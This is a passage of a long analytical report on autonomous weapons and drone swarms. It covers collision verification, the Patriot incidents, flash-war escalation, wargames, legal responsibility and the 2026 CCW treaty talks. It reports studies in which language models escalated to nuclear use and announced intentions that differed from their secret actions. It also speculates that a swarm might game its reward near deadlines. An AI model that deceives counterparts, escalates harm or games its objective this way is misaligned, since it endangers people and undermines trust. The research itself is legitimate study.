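Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, did this outdoors with eight quadcopters. About twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it stopped and hovered. To test the system, the researchers ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced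 collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact.

The 140 successes are strong evidence by the standards of the field, but they are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent. The true limit may be higher, because drones that responded to the same order were not independent tests.

The proof holds only if the motion model is accurate and the messages arrive. On average, the drones received only about 60 per cent of the messages they should have. Phillips and colleagues calculated that at least one of five messages in a row would get through 99 per cent of the time, since the chance of losing all five is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 per cent. This assumes that losses are independent, but a jammer can block every message for several seconds. Even with independent losses, if jamming blocked 90 per cent of messages, the chance of receiving at least one of five would fall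 to 41 per cent.

The check would also hinder an attack. Two drones flying straight at each other at their top speed of 10 metres a second would stop about 80 metres apart. Drones converging on one tank from several sides would trigger the check repeatedly, then hover within range of the enemy until the ground station sent an all-clear. An army would have to relax the check for the final approach, when collisions are most likely.

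### Staged trials

In staged trials, engineers move from a simulator to a few unarmed drones, then to larger groups and finally to live weapons. Each stage can expose faults that the previous one could not. The simulator that Phillips and colleagues used assumed perfect radio links, so only outdoor flights could show how many messages the drones would lose. In the first flights, a calculation with a limit of 5 milliseconds sometimes took about 16, and the researchers corrected this before the second round.

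Such trials are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling or verifying groups of robots and found that only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment and only 1 per cent involved more than three drones.

Staged trials give a weaker guarantee than a proof because they cover only the conditions tested. They don't reduce the swarm's performance in flight, but they delay its use. Their greatest weakness is that a trial with eight drones won't reveal a fault that appears only among 80, so each increase in numbers needs its own trial.

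### How tight to make the limits

Hälterlein warns that too little control over a swarm leaves harmful behaviour unchecked, while too much removes the adaptability that makes the swarm useful and may even cause the behaviour people wanted to prevent.

Limits on results usually reduce a swarm's performance less than limits on methods do. A rule that drones must fly in approved formations would block most unexpected solutions, good and bad. A rule that no bomb may fall within 300 metres of friendly troops leaves the swarm free to find new ways of attacking, and reduces performance only when the best attack would break the rule.

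But people can write such rules only for harms they have thought of. A swarm that obeyed all of them might still cut a hospital's electricity by attacking a truck beside a power line. Before releasing a new version, engineers and officers therefore need to watch recordings of its strangest successes to find out how it achieved them, which a high score does not show.

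## Fast fighting between autonomous forces

Engineers can review recordings of their own swarm succeeding in unexpected ways, but they can't test it against enemy software they have never seen. This is more dangerous in intense combat, where many threats arrive at once and an operator who can properly check two targets a minute soon falls behind. Jamming cuts the links the operator would use to correct a mistake, while decoys and false signals make mistakes more likely. The enemy's machines also react to the swarm's actions, so an error that would be harmless in a trial can trigger a response.

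Suppose a swarm guarding a supply base detects 30 approaching drones, 20 of which are decoys. An operator with a video link could pick out some of the decoys, but the enemy is jamming the link. No human on either side makes a decision once the fight begins. The swarm sends interceptors after all 30, as it was designed to do, and the enemy's software, also working as designed, directs a second wave through the gap the interceptors leave.

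There is no public record of two large swarms fighting each other like this. The closest experience comes from air defences. Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that since at least the 1980s, countries have had defences that can fire automatically.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best documented case of people deferring to an automated defence under pressure comes from the American Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq war. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes the case in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

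The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft and missiles are much easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the mode seemed to work well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 but "got nowhere".

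On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its crew fired on the aircraft under self-defence rules, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Both airmen died. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, cites the British inquiry's finding that the crew had about one minute to decide.

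Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The F/A-18 was shot down because a safeguard failed. After the Tornado incident, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Then interference between radars produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's defence ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley says the officer either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

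*Machine Failing* counts the three incidents among 12 Patriot engagements, or 25 per cent, while Hawley counts two among 11. The difference is probably the F-16, which Patriot tracked but did not fire at. Both figures are alarming, though they come from very few engagements.

Deference to the machine explains the loss of the Tornado better than that of the F/A-18, which was lost mainly because of confusion about what an order would do. Even in the Tornado case, the operators trusted the system partly because they were following their training. MIT Technology Review quotes the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, as finding that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The Army had expected heavy missile attacks, for which automatic operation made more sense. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* adds that watching a machine and overriding its occasional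 errors is hard to do well.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. Exercises had shown that Patriot was bad at telling friend from foe, but the contractor's development process gave operators little chance to complain until it was too late to change the design. This is consistent with Hawley's account, because a crew with a minute to decide had no way to correct a fault that the Army had known about for years.

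Keeping a person in charge is not enough by itself to prevent mistaken attacks. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported it as descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to work it out from successive altitude readings during the fight.

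### The flash war argument

The F-16 incident was a very short exchange between a machine and a person on the same side. A radar locked on, a pilot took this as the start of an attack, and he fired. Scharre's worry is about what happens when machines on opposing sides do this repeatedly. A flash war is rapid escalation that occurs when opposing automated systems react to each other before people can intervene. The argument rests on four premises:

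1. **Speed.** Automated forces act faster than people can follow, and each side has to keep up with the other.
2. **Mutual reaction.** Each side's machines treat the other's actions as a reason to act.
3. **Unknown software.** Neither side has tested its machines against the other's.
4. **No shared stop.** Nobody can halt both sides at once.

If all four premises hold, a small incident can grow into a battle that neither government chose. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described the pressure behind the first premise when he asked how America would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. A single army can do most about the second premise, because its engineers decide how its machines respond. The third is almost always true, because armies keep their software secret.

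In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his 2023 book, Scharre calls a war beyond human control unlikely in the near or even medium term. In the interview, he suggested it might take 30 or 40 years, though much less in cyberspace. He also expected that militaries would take perhaps 15 to 20 years to start using small swarms against targets that people had approved. Ukrainian units already do this, so his other estimates may also be too long.

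### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's model for a flash war is an American stock market crash that lasted minutes. A fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the share prices of 500 large companies, between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Fast trading programs then passed about 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in 14 seconds while prices fell.

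At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave people time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also shows prices stabilising after the pause. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that broad market indexes fell more than 5 per cent in five minutes, then regained almost all of it in the next 90 seconds. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, although the market was now rising.

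The comparison with war holds in several ways. Programs that each followed their own rules produced a result their owners did not want, too quickly for people to stop it. The program that kept selling also resembles a swarm that carries on with a task after the situation has changed.

The comparison with the stock market fails because armies have no common referee who could stop the fighting. An exchange can halt every trader at once, and in June 2010 regulators required all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades from the day of the crash, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. A country that loses a ship also has a reason to retaliate, whereas low prices gave investors a reason to come back and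 buy.

But the supply of weapons limits a war, whereas traders can sell the same contract again and again. A force with 200 one-way attack drones can make at most 200 attacks before it needs more. Distance also slows a war. Scharre estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive and that a large exchange could last about ten hours. A flash war with physical weapons would therefore probably be a series of fast bursts separated by pauses. The comparison with the crash is much closer in cyberspace, where nothing has to travel or be reloaded.

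### How many moves come before the first human decision

Suppose two automated systems take turns, each replying half a second after the other, and a person needs ten seconds to understand the situation and decide. In that time the systems make 20 moves. Ten seconds may be too short for a good decision. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* says that people who take less than a minute to decide tend to overlook contradictory evidence and suppress doubt. If the person took a full minute, the systems would make 120 moves.

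However, a move can be a decision or a physical effect, and these take very different amounts of time. The table assumes that each side waits for the other's move to take effect before it replies, and that drones fly at 20 metres a second.

| Move | Time to take effect | Moves in 10 seconds | Moves in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming or another electronic reply | 0.5 seconds | 20 | 120 |
| Drone attack from 200 metres | 10 seconds | 1 | 6 |
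| Drone attack from 2 kilometres | 100 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Long-range missile | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 |

A person who needs a minute to intervene can therefore still do so before drones arrive from two kilometres away, provided the link works and the drones can turn back. But if the systems respond to a launch instead of waiting for an impact, both sides could launch everything they have within seconds. People would then have only the flight time to recall the weapons, and many missiles cannot be recalled.

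Whether an exchange grows or dies down depends on how strong each reply is compared with the move before it, not on how fast the replies come. If every reply is 10 per cent stronger than the move before it, the twentieth reply is almost seven times as strong as the original move, while if every reply is 10 per cent weaker, the twentieth has only about an eighth of the original strength. A fast exchange between two systems that each reply with less force than they received would die down before anyone noticed it.

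Suppose Blue's engineers have made their system cautious, so that each reply is 10 per cent weaker than the attack it answers, while each of Red's replies is 30 per cent stronger. Each pair of replies then raises the level of force by 17 per cent, and after ten pairs it has almost quintupled. To calm the exchange, Blue would have to answer with less than 77 per cent of the force it received. But Blue doesn't know Red's figure, and in tests against a copy of its own system, every exchange would have died down.

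### RAND's war game with thinking machines

RAND, an American research organisation, explored these questions in a war game and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes the moves.

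In the wargame, the United States and Japan held exercises near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, while China only watched. Later, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to its submarines, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. The allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot the aircraft down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, and the fleets withdrew. The game ended with the Americans considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

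RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. But the players' moves suggest that misunderstanding was at least as important. A plan that came from software baffled the Americans, and China seems to have thought it could destroy uncrewed machines at little risk. Neither misunderstanding depended on fast reactions. This was also a single game with human players, so it is better evidence of how people might misjudge one another's machines than of how the machines would behave.

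RAND also judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at risk are machines. This was largely true of the American and Japanese side. China had the opposite arrangement, with AI making many decisions and people aboard the submarine. The American and Japanese side was more restrained but lost the initiative, because China kept choosing when to escalate.

### Language models that advise leaders

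The next two studies are about strategic advice, which is a different problem from controlling a swarm. A swarm's software might assign drones to target trucks within half a second. A government might ask a language model whether to attack at all, and leaders could take hours to consider its answer. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists both fast tactical weapons and planners' reliance on brittle recommendations as dangers, but we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

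In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The same model ran all eight countries in a simulation. On each turn, each country chose from 27 actions, from opening trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in total.

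They scored escalation on a scale from minus 2 for a conciliatory action to 28 for conventional violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. None of the models showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the four models with safety training. With no initial conflict, its average score rose from about 10 to 26, and about one action in 500 was nuclear. GPT-4 did not use nuclear weapons in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time.

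These models are now very old, and most of the increases between the start and end of the simulations were not statistically significant. The study is still useful as an early sign that training could make a large difference. It couldn't test what happens when one side faces unfamiliar software, because every country used the same model. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might have made the agents more or less aggressive, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examines this question of control.

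In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, set different models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

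| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory option the models chose was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats and attacks also did not work well as deterrents, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of them.

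GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of games without one. Without a deadline, it also lost every game against another model. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the difference.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Simulated accidents affected 86 per cent of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the escalation looked deliberate to the other side.

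The high rate of nuclear use is partly a product of the game. Models played leaders with assigned personalities, they were sometimes told that an opportunity might not come again, and the game had a winner. Payne did not have people play the same scenarios for comparison, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have also replaced all three he tested. His most useful finding for buyers of such software is probably the effect of deadlines, because a test without one would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

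None of this is direct evidence about flash wars, because speed did not cause the escalation. The models escalated even though they had time to write about 780,000 words of reasoning, so a government could slow these decisions down and still get bad advice from them.

### When a slow defence fails

Slowing down can be impossible at the tactical level. Some armoured vehicles carry systems that automatically shoot at incoming anti-tank rockets. If a soldier fires a rocket from 200 metres away and it flies at 200 metres a second, the defence has one second to respond. An army that required ten seconds of human thought before the system fired would lose the vehicle and its crew. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles also has too little time for this. This lack of time is the best argument for giving machines the authority to fire.

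The argument supports fast interception much better than fast retaliation. Software can shoot down a rocket within a second and leave a person to decide whether to attack the soldier who fired it. This division fails when the attackers have more rockets than the defenders have interceptors, because destroying the launcher may then be the only defence that works. But it would work in many ordinary cases and remove much of the mutual reaction that a flash war depends on.

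Machines can also wait in situations where people can't. A sailor who thinks a missile is coming may reasonably fire out of fear. An uncrewed patrol boat has no crew to protect, so its owner can order it to hold fire until something hits it. Few admirals would give the same order to a ship with a hundred sailors on board. Suppose nine out of ten alarms are false. Over ten alarms, an owner who waits loses one boat, while one who fires every time makes nine unprovoked attacks.

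RAND's game supports this reply but also shows its weakness. In the game, China attacked uncrewed aircraft partly because no one would die, so an uncrewed boat that never shoots first may attract more attacks than a crewed ship would. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better for this reason. Waiting is also a poor option for a machine that protects people. If an uncrewed interceptor guarding a barracks waits, it puts the soldiers' lives at risk.

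### Brakes on escalation

An army cannot stop every side in a battle the way an exchange can halt all trading, but several measures can slow or stop some of the fighting. Some apply only to one side's own weapons, while others need some cooperation from the enemy.

An expiry time ends a machine's permission to attack unless a person renews it, which can help to end a war. CNAS (2021), the think tank where Scharre works, warns that handing operations to machines could make it much harder to stop fighting. A swarm that has lost its communications link might keep attacking after a ceasefire, and an expiry time would limit how long it could do so. An expiry time does little to limit the first burst of fighting, however, because machines that move every half second can make 240 moves in two minutes.

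A limit on the number of attacks would act sooner. A swarm might be allowed to make five, then have to wait for a person. This would be a simple version of the market circuit breakers that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes adapting for military AI. But the limit would stop only one side. An enemy who learned the number could use up the five attacks with decoys, then strike while the swarm was waiting.

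Payne's results suggest that a language model may gamble as a deadline approaches, and a trained swarm could do something similar for a simpler reason. If its score rewards only destroyed targets, attacking a doubtful target in the last ten seconds is worth more than bringing the bomb home. Engineers would need to reward the swarm for bringing back unused bombs, or at least make sure it loses no points for doing so.

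Defensive-only modes allow machines to intercept weapons but not to attack whoever launched them. They are probably the most practical restraint, because an army can adopt them without the enemy's agreement and still protect its people. But Patriot, a defensive system, killed three allied airmen, and the F-16 pilot treated a defensive radar as a threat and attacked it. A defensive mode is more reassuring when the enemy can see its limits, as with an interceptor that can fly only five kilometres. The enemy can't see a software setting, and an operator can change it in seconds.

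Agreed signals could help machines avoid dangerous encounters. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game on this subject that Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, ran with Stanford's Hoover Institution. The players faced a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. Existing rules fitted these machines badly because some require a lookout on duty at all times, which an uncrewed vessel cannot have, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

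The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt clear rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused or cheated. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its machines to behave that way anyway, and that having one predictable side is safer than having none. His argument is convincing for preventing collisions in peacetime but weaker once fighting has started, when an enemy can imitate a signal of peaceful intent to get closer. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

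Hotlines connect people, so they are too slow to interrupt a fast exchange. During a five-minute call between two headquarters, there is time for 600 half-second moves. Hotlines are more useful beforehand, to warn of an exercise, and afterwards, to explain that an attack was an accident. Payne's games left out this kind of private explanation, though a real enemy might not believe it anyway. A hotline also needs a pause in the fighting, which an expiry time or an empty launcher could provide. If both sides' permissions lapsed after two minutes, the commanders could at least talk before either renewed the attack.

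## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

The law of war places duties on people and states, not on machines. If software attacks the wrong truck, the people who launched the attack may have broken the law. Anyone who plans or orders an attack has three main duties. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution means doing what is feasible to check the target and reduce harm, and stopping the attack if it becomes clear that it would breach either of the other duties.

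All three depend on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so an honest mistake need not be a crime. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his retreating troops lay waste to northern Norway because he wrongly thought Soviet forces were close behind. Because the danger had looked real to him, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948, though it convicted him of others. His mistake was about the enemy, whereas a commander who releases a swarm may be unable to say what her own weapon will do.

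### What a commander has to foresee

An artillery officer can't say where each shell will land, but knows how far shells usually scatter and can keep the fire away from a village. The officer can therefore predict the attack's overall effects. The law mainly concerns those effects, since proportionality depends on how much harm the attacker expects, not on which shell will cause it.

UNIDIR, the United Nations institute that published Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study of swarms, applied a similar distinction to machines in Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). The report describes a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may work perfectly, yet nobody can predict which way it will turn, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. A swarm that divides up targets in flight is unpredictable in the same way. This matters little in a valley that contains only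 enemy soldiers, but a great deal if civilians are there too, for example at a market.

A commander may need to know more than the average harm a swarm causes. Suppose one swarm has a 10 per cent chance of killing one civilian on each mission, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 100. Both kill one civilian every ten missions on average. In 300 realistic trials, the first swarm's fault would appear about 30 times, but there is about a 74 per cent chance that the second's would not appear at all. A commander who relied on the trials would probably choose the second, more dangerous swarm for a mission near a town. A physical limit, such as a bomb too small to kill 100 people, would protect the town better than more trials.

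The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others within limits on targets, area and time, and would keep them away from places where civilians are present. An ICRC working paper (2026) proposes banning systems that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would exclude a civilian pickup carrying ammunition, which is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it that way. Armies could not use autonomous weapons against some lawful targets under this rule, but the software would not have to make a judgement that depends on context more than appearance.

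### Simpson's argument about blame

Simpson argues that a person can be in the loop without being truly responsible. His first example is based on Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles at ranges of 1.5 to 5.5 kilometres. An operator either approves its fire or watches while it fires by itself. Simpson imagines a later version that has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds, all within 500 metres, and fires only while the operator holds down a button.

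The system does nothing without the operator's approval, but she has five milliseconds per target and no real alternative to holding the button. Simpson finds it "highly dubious" that she is responsible for the individual shots. Armed forces might still like the arrangement because they could protect the institution by holding a named sailor liable for an illegal attack, which Simpson calls exploitative.

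His second step applies the same reasoning to a commander whose software recommends a plan that breaks accepted rules. She may have hours to think, but if she can't assess the plan itself, she can only ask how reliable the system usually is. Those who bought, tested and approved the system were responsible for establishing its reliability.

Responsibility therefore moves to the people and institutions that authorise the system and regulate its use. A commander who uses it as they instructed escapes blame for a bad result. Simpson thinks this applies to the system's ordinary recommendations as well as its strange ones, and that the commander would also lose the credit for victories. He expects a "post-heroic era of warfare", in which leadership matters mostly at the lowest levels, where soldiers still have to overcome fear.

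In his last step, Simpson separates responsibility from blame. Some person or organisation is always responsible, but may have done nothing wrong. An official might approve a swarm after honest tests show that it endangers fewer civilians than artillery would, and the swarm might still kill a farmer. Simpson accepts this only if the risk to civilians is lower than it would be from a force without such weapons, and as low as technology allows. An army also may not make its own soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger.

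The argument is strongest in the first example, because nobody can assess a target in five milliseconds. It is weaker for the commander, who can often check part of a plan. She should answer for whatever she could have checked, even if she could not check the rest. Simpson's argument also depends on the approving officials knowing what they have approved. They cannot sensibly take responsibility for a swarm whose software has changed many times since they reviewed it.

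### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reaches the harsher conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some attacks by autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering. He argues that blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that it might choose badly, especially if it had since learned from experience. The commander did not control its choice, and the machine can't suffer punishment in any meaningful sense. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to fully control but is not fully responsible either.

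Others call this problem the "responsibility gap". Sparrow thinks fighting justly requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Simpson agrees that there may be nobody to blame but denies that this alone makes the weapon unjust. An ordinary missile with a hidden manufacturing fault can also kill civilians without anyone being to blame, and few people would ban missiles for that reason. Sparrow could reply that the missile has broken down, whereas the aircraft in his example is working as designed when it chooses targets.

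Sparrow's responsibility gap is widest for a machine that directs its own actions over a long period. The swarms known to have been used in combat had much less autonomy, because a person chose the target or at least the search area. A commander who picks an area full of civilians has made a mistake of her own, whatever the drones then do. The gap would grow if armies gave swarms larger search areas, longer missions and software that kept learning in the field.

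Many lawyers and officers hold the simpler view that commanders answer for whatever they choose to deploy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes this as the legal position, but adds that accountability is less clear when software selects the targets. The simpler view gives a commander a strong reason to refuse a swarm she doesn't understand. Simpson's account weakens that reason, because following the instructions would protect her.

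A commander may not be criminally liable for everything her swarm does. Command responsibility covers superiors who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and who failed to stop or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander herself intended the harm or knowingly took an unjustified risk. That would be difficult the first time a swarm did something nobody expected. Her state could still owe compensation, because a state can be liable even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

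Holding the nearest person liable can also punish someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Punishing only the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado would have made them a moral crumple zone, since the Army already knew about the system's fault.

It is fairer to ask what each person could know and change. The table applies this question to a swarm that attacks a civilian truck.

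| Person | What they decide | When they would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software recognises and ranks targets | They hid a failure in testing |
| Approving official | Where and how units may use the swarm | They allowed uses that nobody had tested |
| Commander | Area, time, target types and whether to launch | They sent it where civilian trucks were likely to be |
| Operator | Individual attacks, if there is time to judge them | They ignored visible signs that the truck was civilian |

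Several of them could be at fault at once. It is also possible that none is, a result Simpson accepts and Sparrow does not.

### National rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every attack. The United States told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. A commander might exercise this judgement by choosing the area and time of an attack, then let the swarm select individual targets.

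Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some weapons that defend crewed ships and bases under a human supervisor who can stop them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions.

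The 2023 version of the directive was still the governing policy in August 2026, when an article in Small Wars Journal urged the Pentagon to specify when a system may operate without a human in the loop. According to the article, the policy was least clear about operations under heavy jamming. The article also proposed keeping a person involved in the decision to kill, which would be stricter than the directive.

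Ukraine's rule is stricter on paper. It forbids the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, and officially the country fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The ban presumably covers the decision to attack rather than steering, because Ukrainian forces openly use drones that fly the last stretch by themselves after a pilot has chosen the target. On that reading, a swarm could lawfully assign drones to targets an operator has marked, but could not search a zone and bomb whatever it finds. The claimed test near Chasiv Yar would have broken the current rule, which Kokhanovskyy wants the government to loosen.

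Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, it said that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, but it contains little on how long a machine may search by itself or who has to understand the machine. An investigator could apply the law only after working out what the software did, and a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

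China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. Its papers from 2018 and 2022 list five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature is close to the concern about tactics nobody foresees. But the papers seem to imply that a weapon must have all five features to be banned. If so, a swarm with a working stop signal would be allowed, and almost any army could accept the ban without giving up a weapon it wanted.

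### The treaty talks and the November 2026 conference

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and produced a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states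 now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, without a human operator intervening.

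The words "operating together" matter for swarms. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which suggests components designed to work as one weapon. In a swarm, one drone may find a truck, a second confirm what it is and a third attack it, and they may swap roles a minute later. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that it may be impossible to say in advance which parts of such a network together form the weapon. The definition also depends on what a system can do, so a surveillance drone might count as part of a weapon merely because it could pass a target to one. States might then have to include the drone in their legal reviews of new weapons. The chair said the new wording meant much the same as the old, but Sari doubts it.

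Countries then disagreed over what to do with the text. Seven proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

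The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Later in the week, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates then argued overnight about a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

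They agreed that the expert group should develop an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, which kept Schialer's timetable but dropped his commitment to a protocol. They left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the group finishes drafting.

Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

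Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That verdict seems about right. Governments have agreed for the first time to write rules, but the states that blocked a binding mandate this year can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

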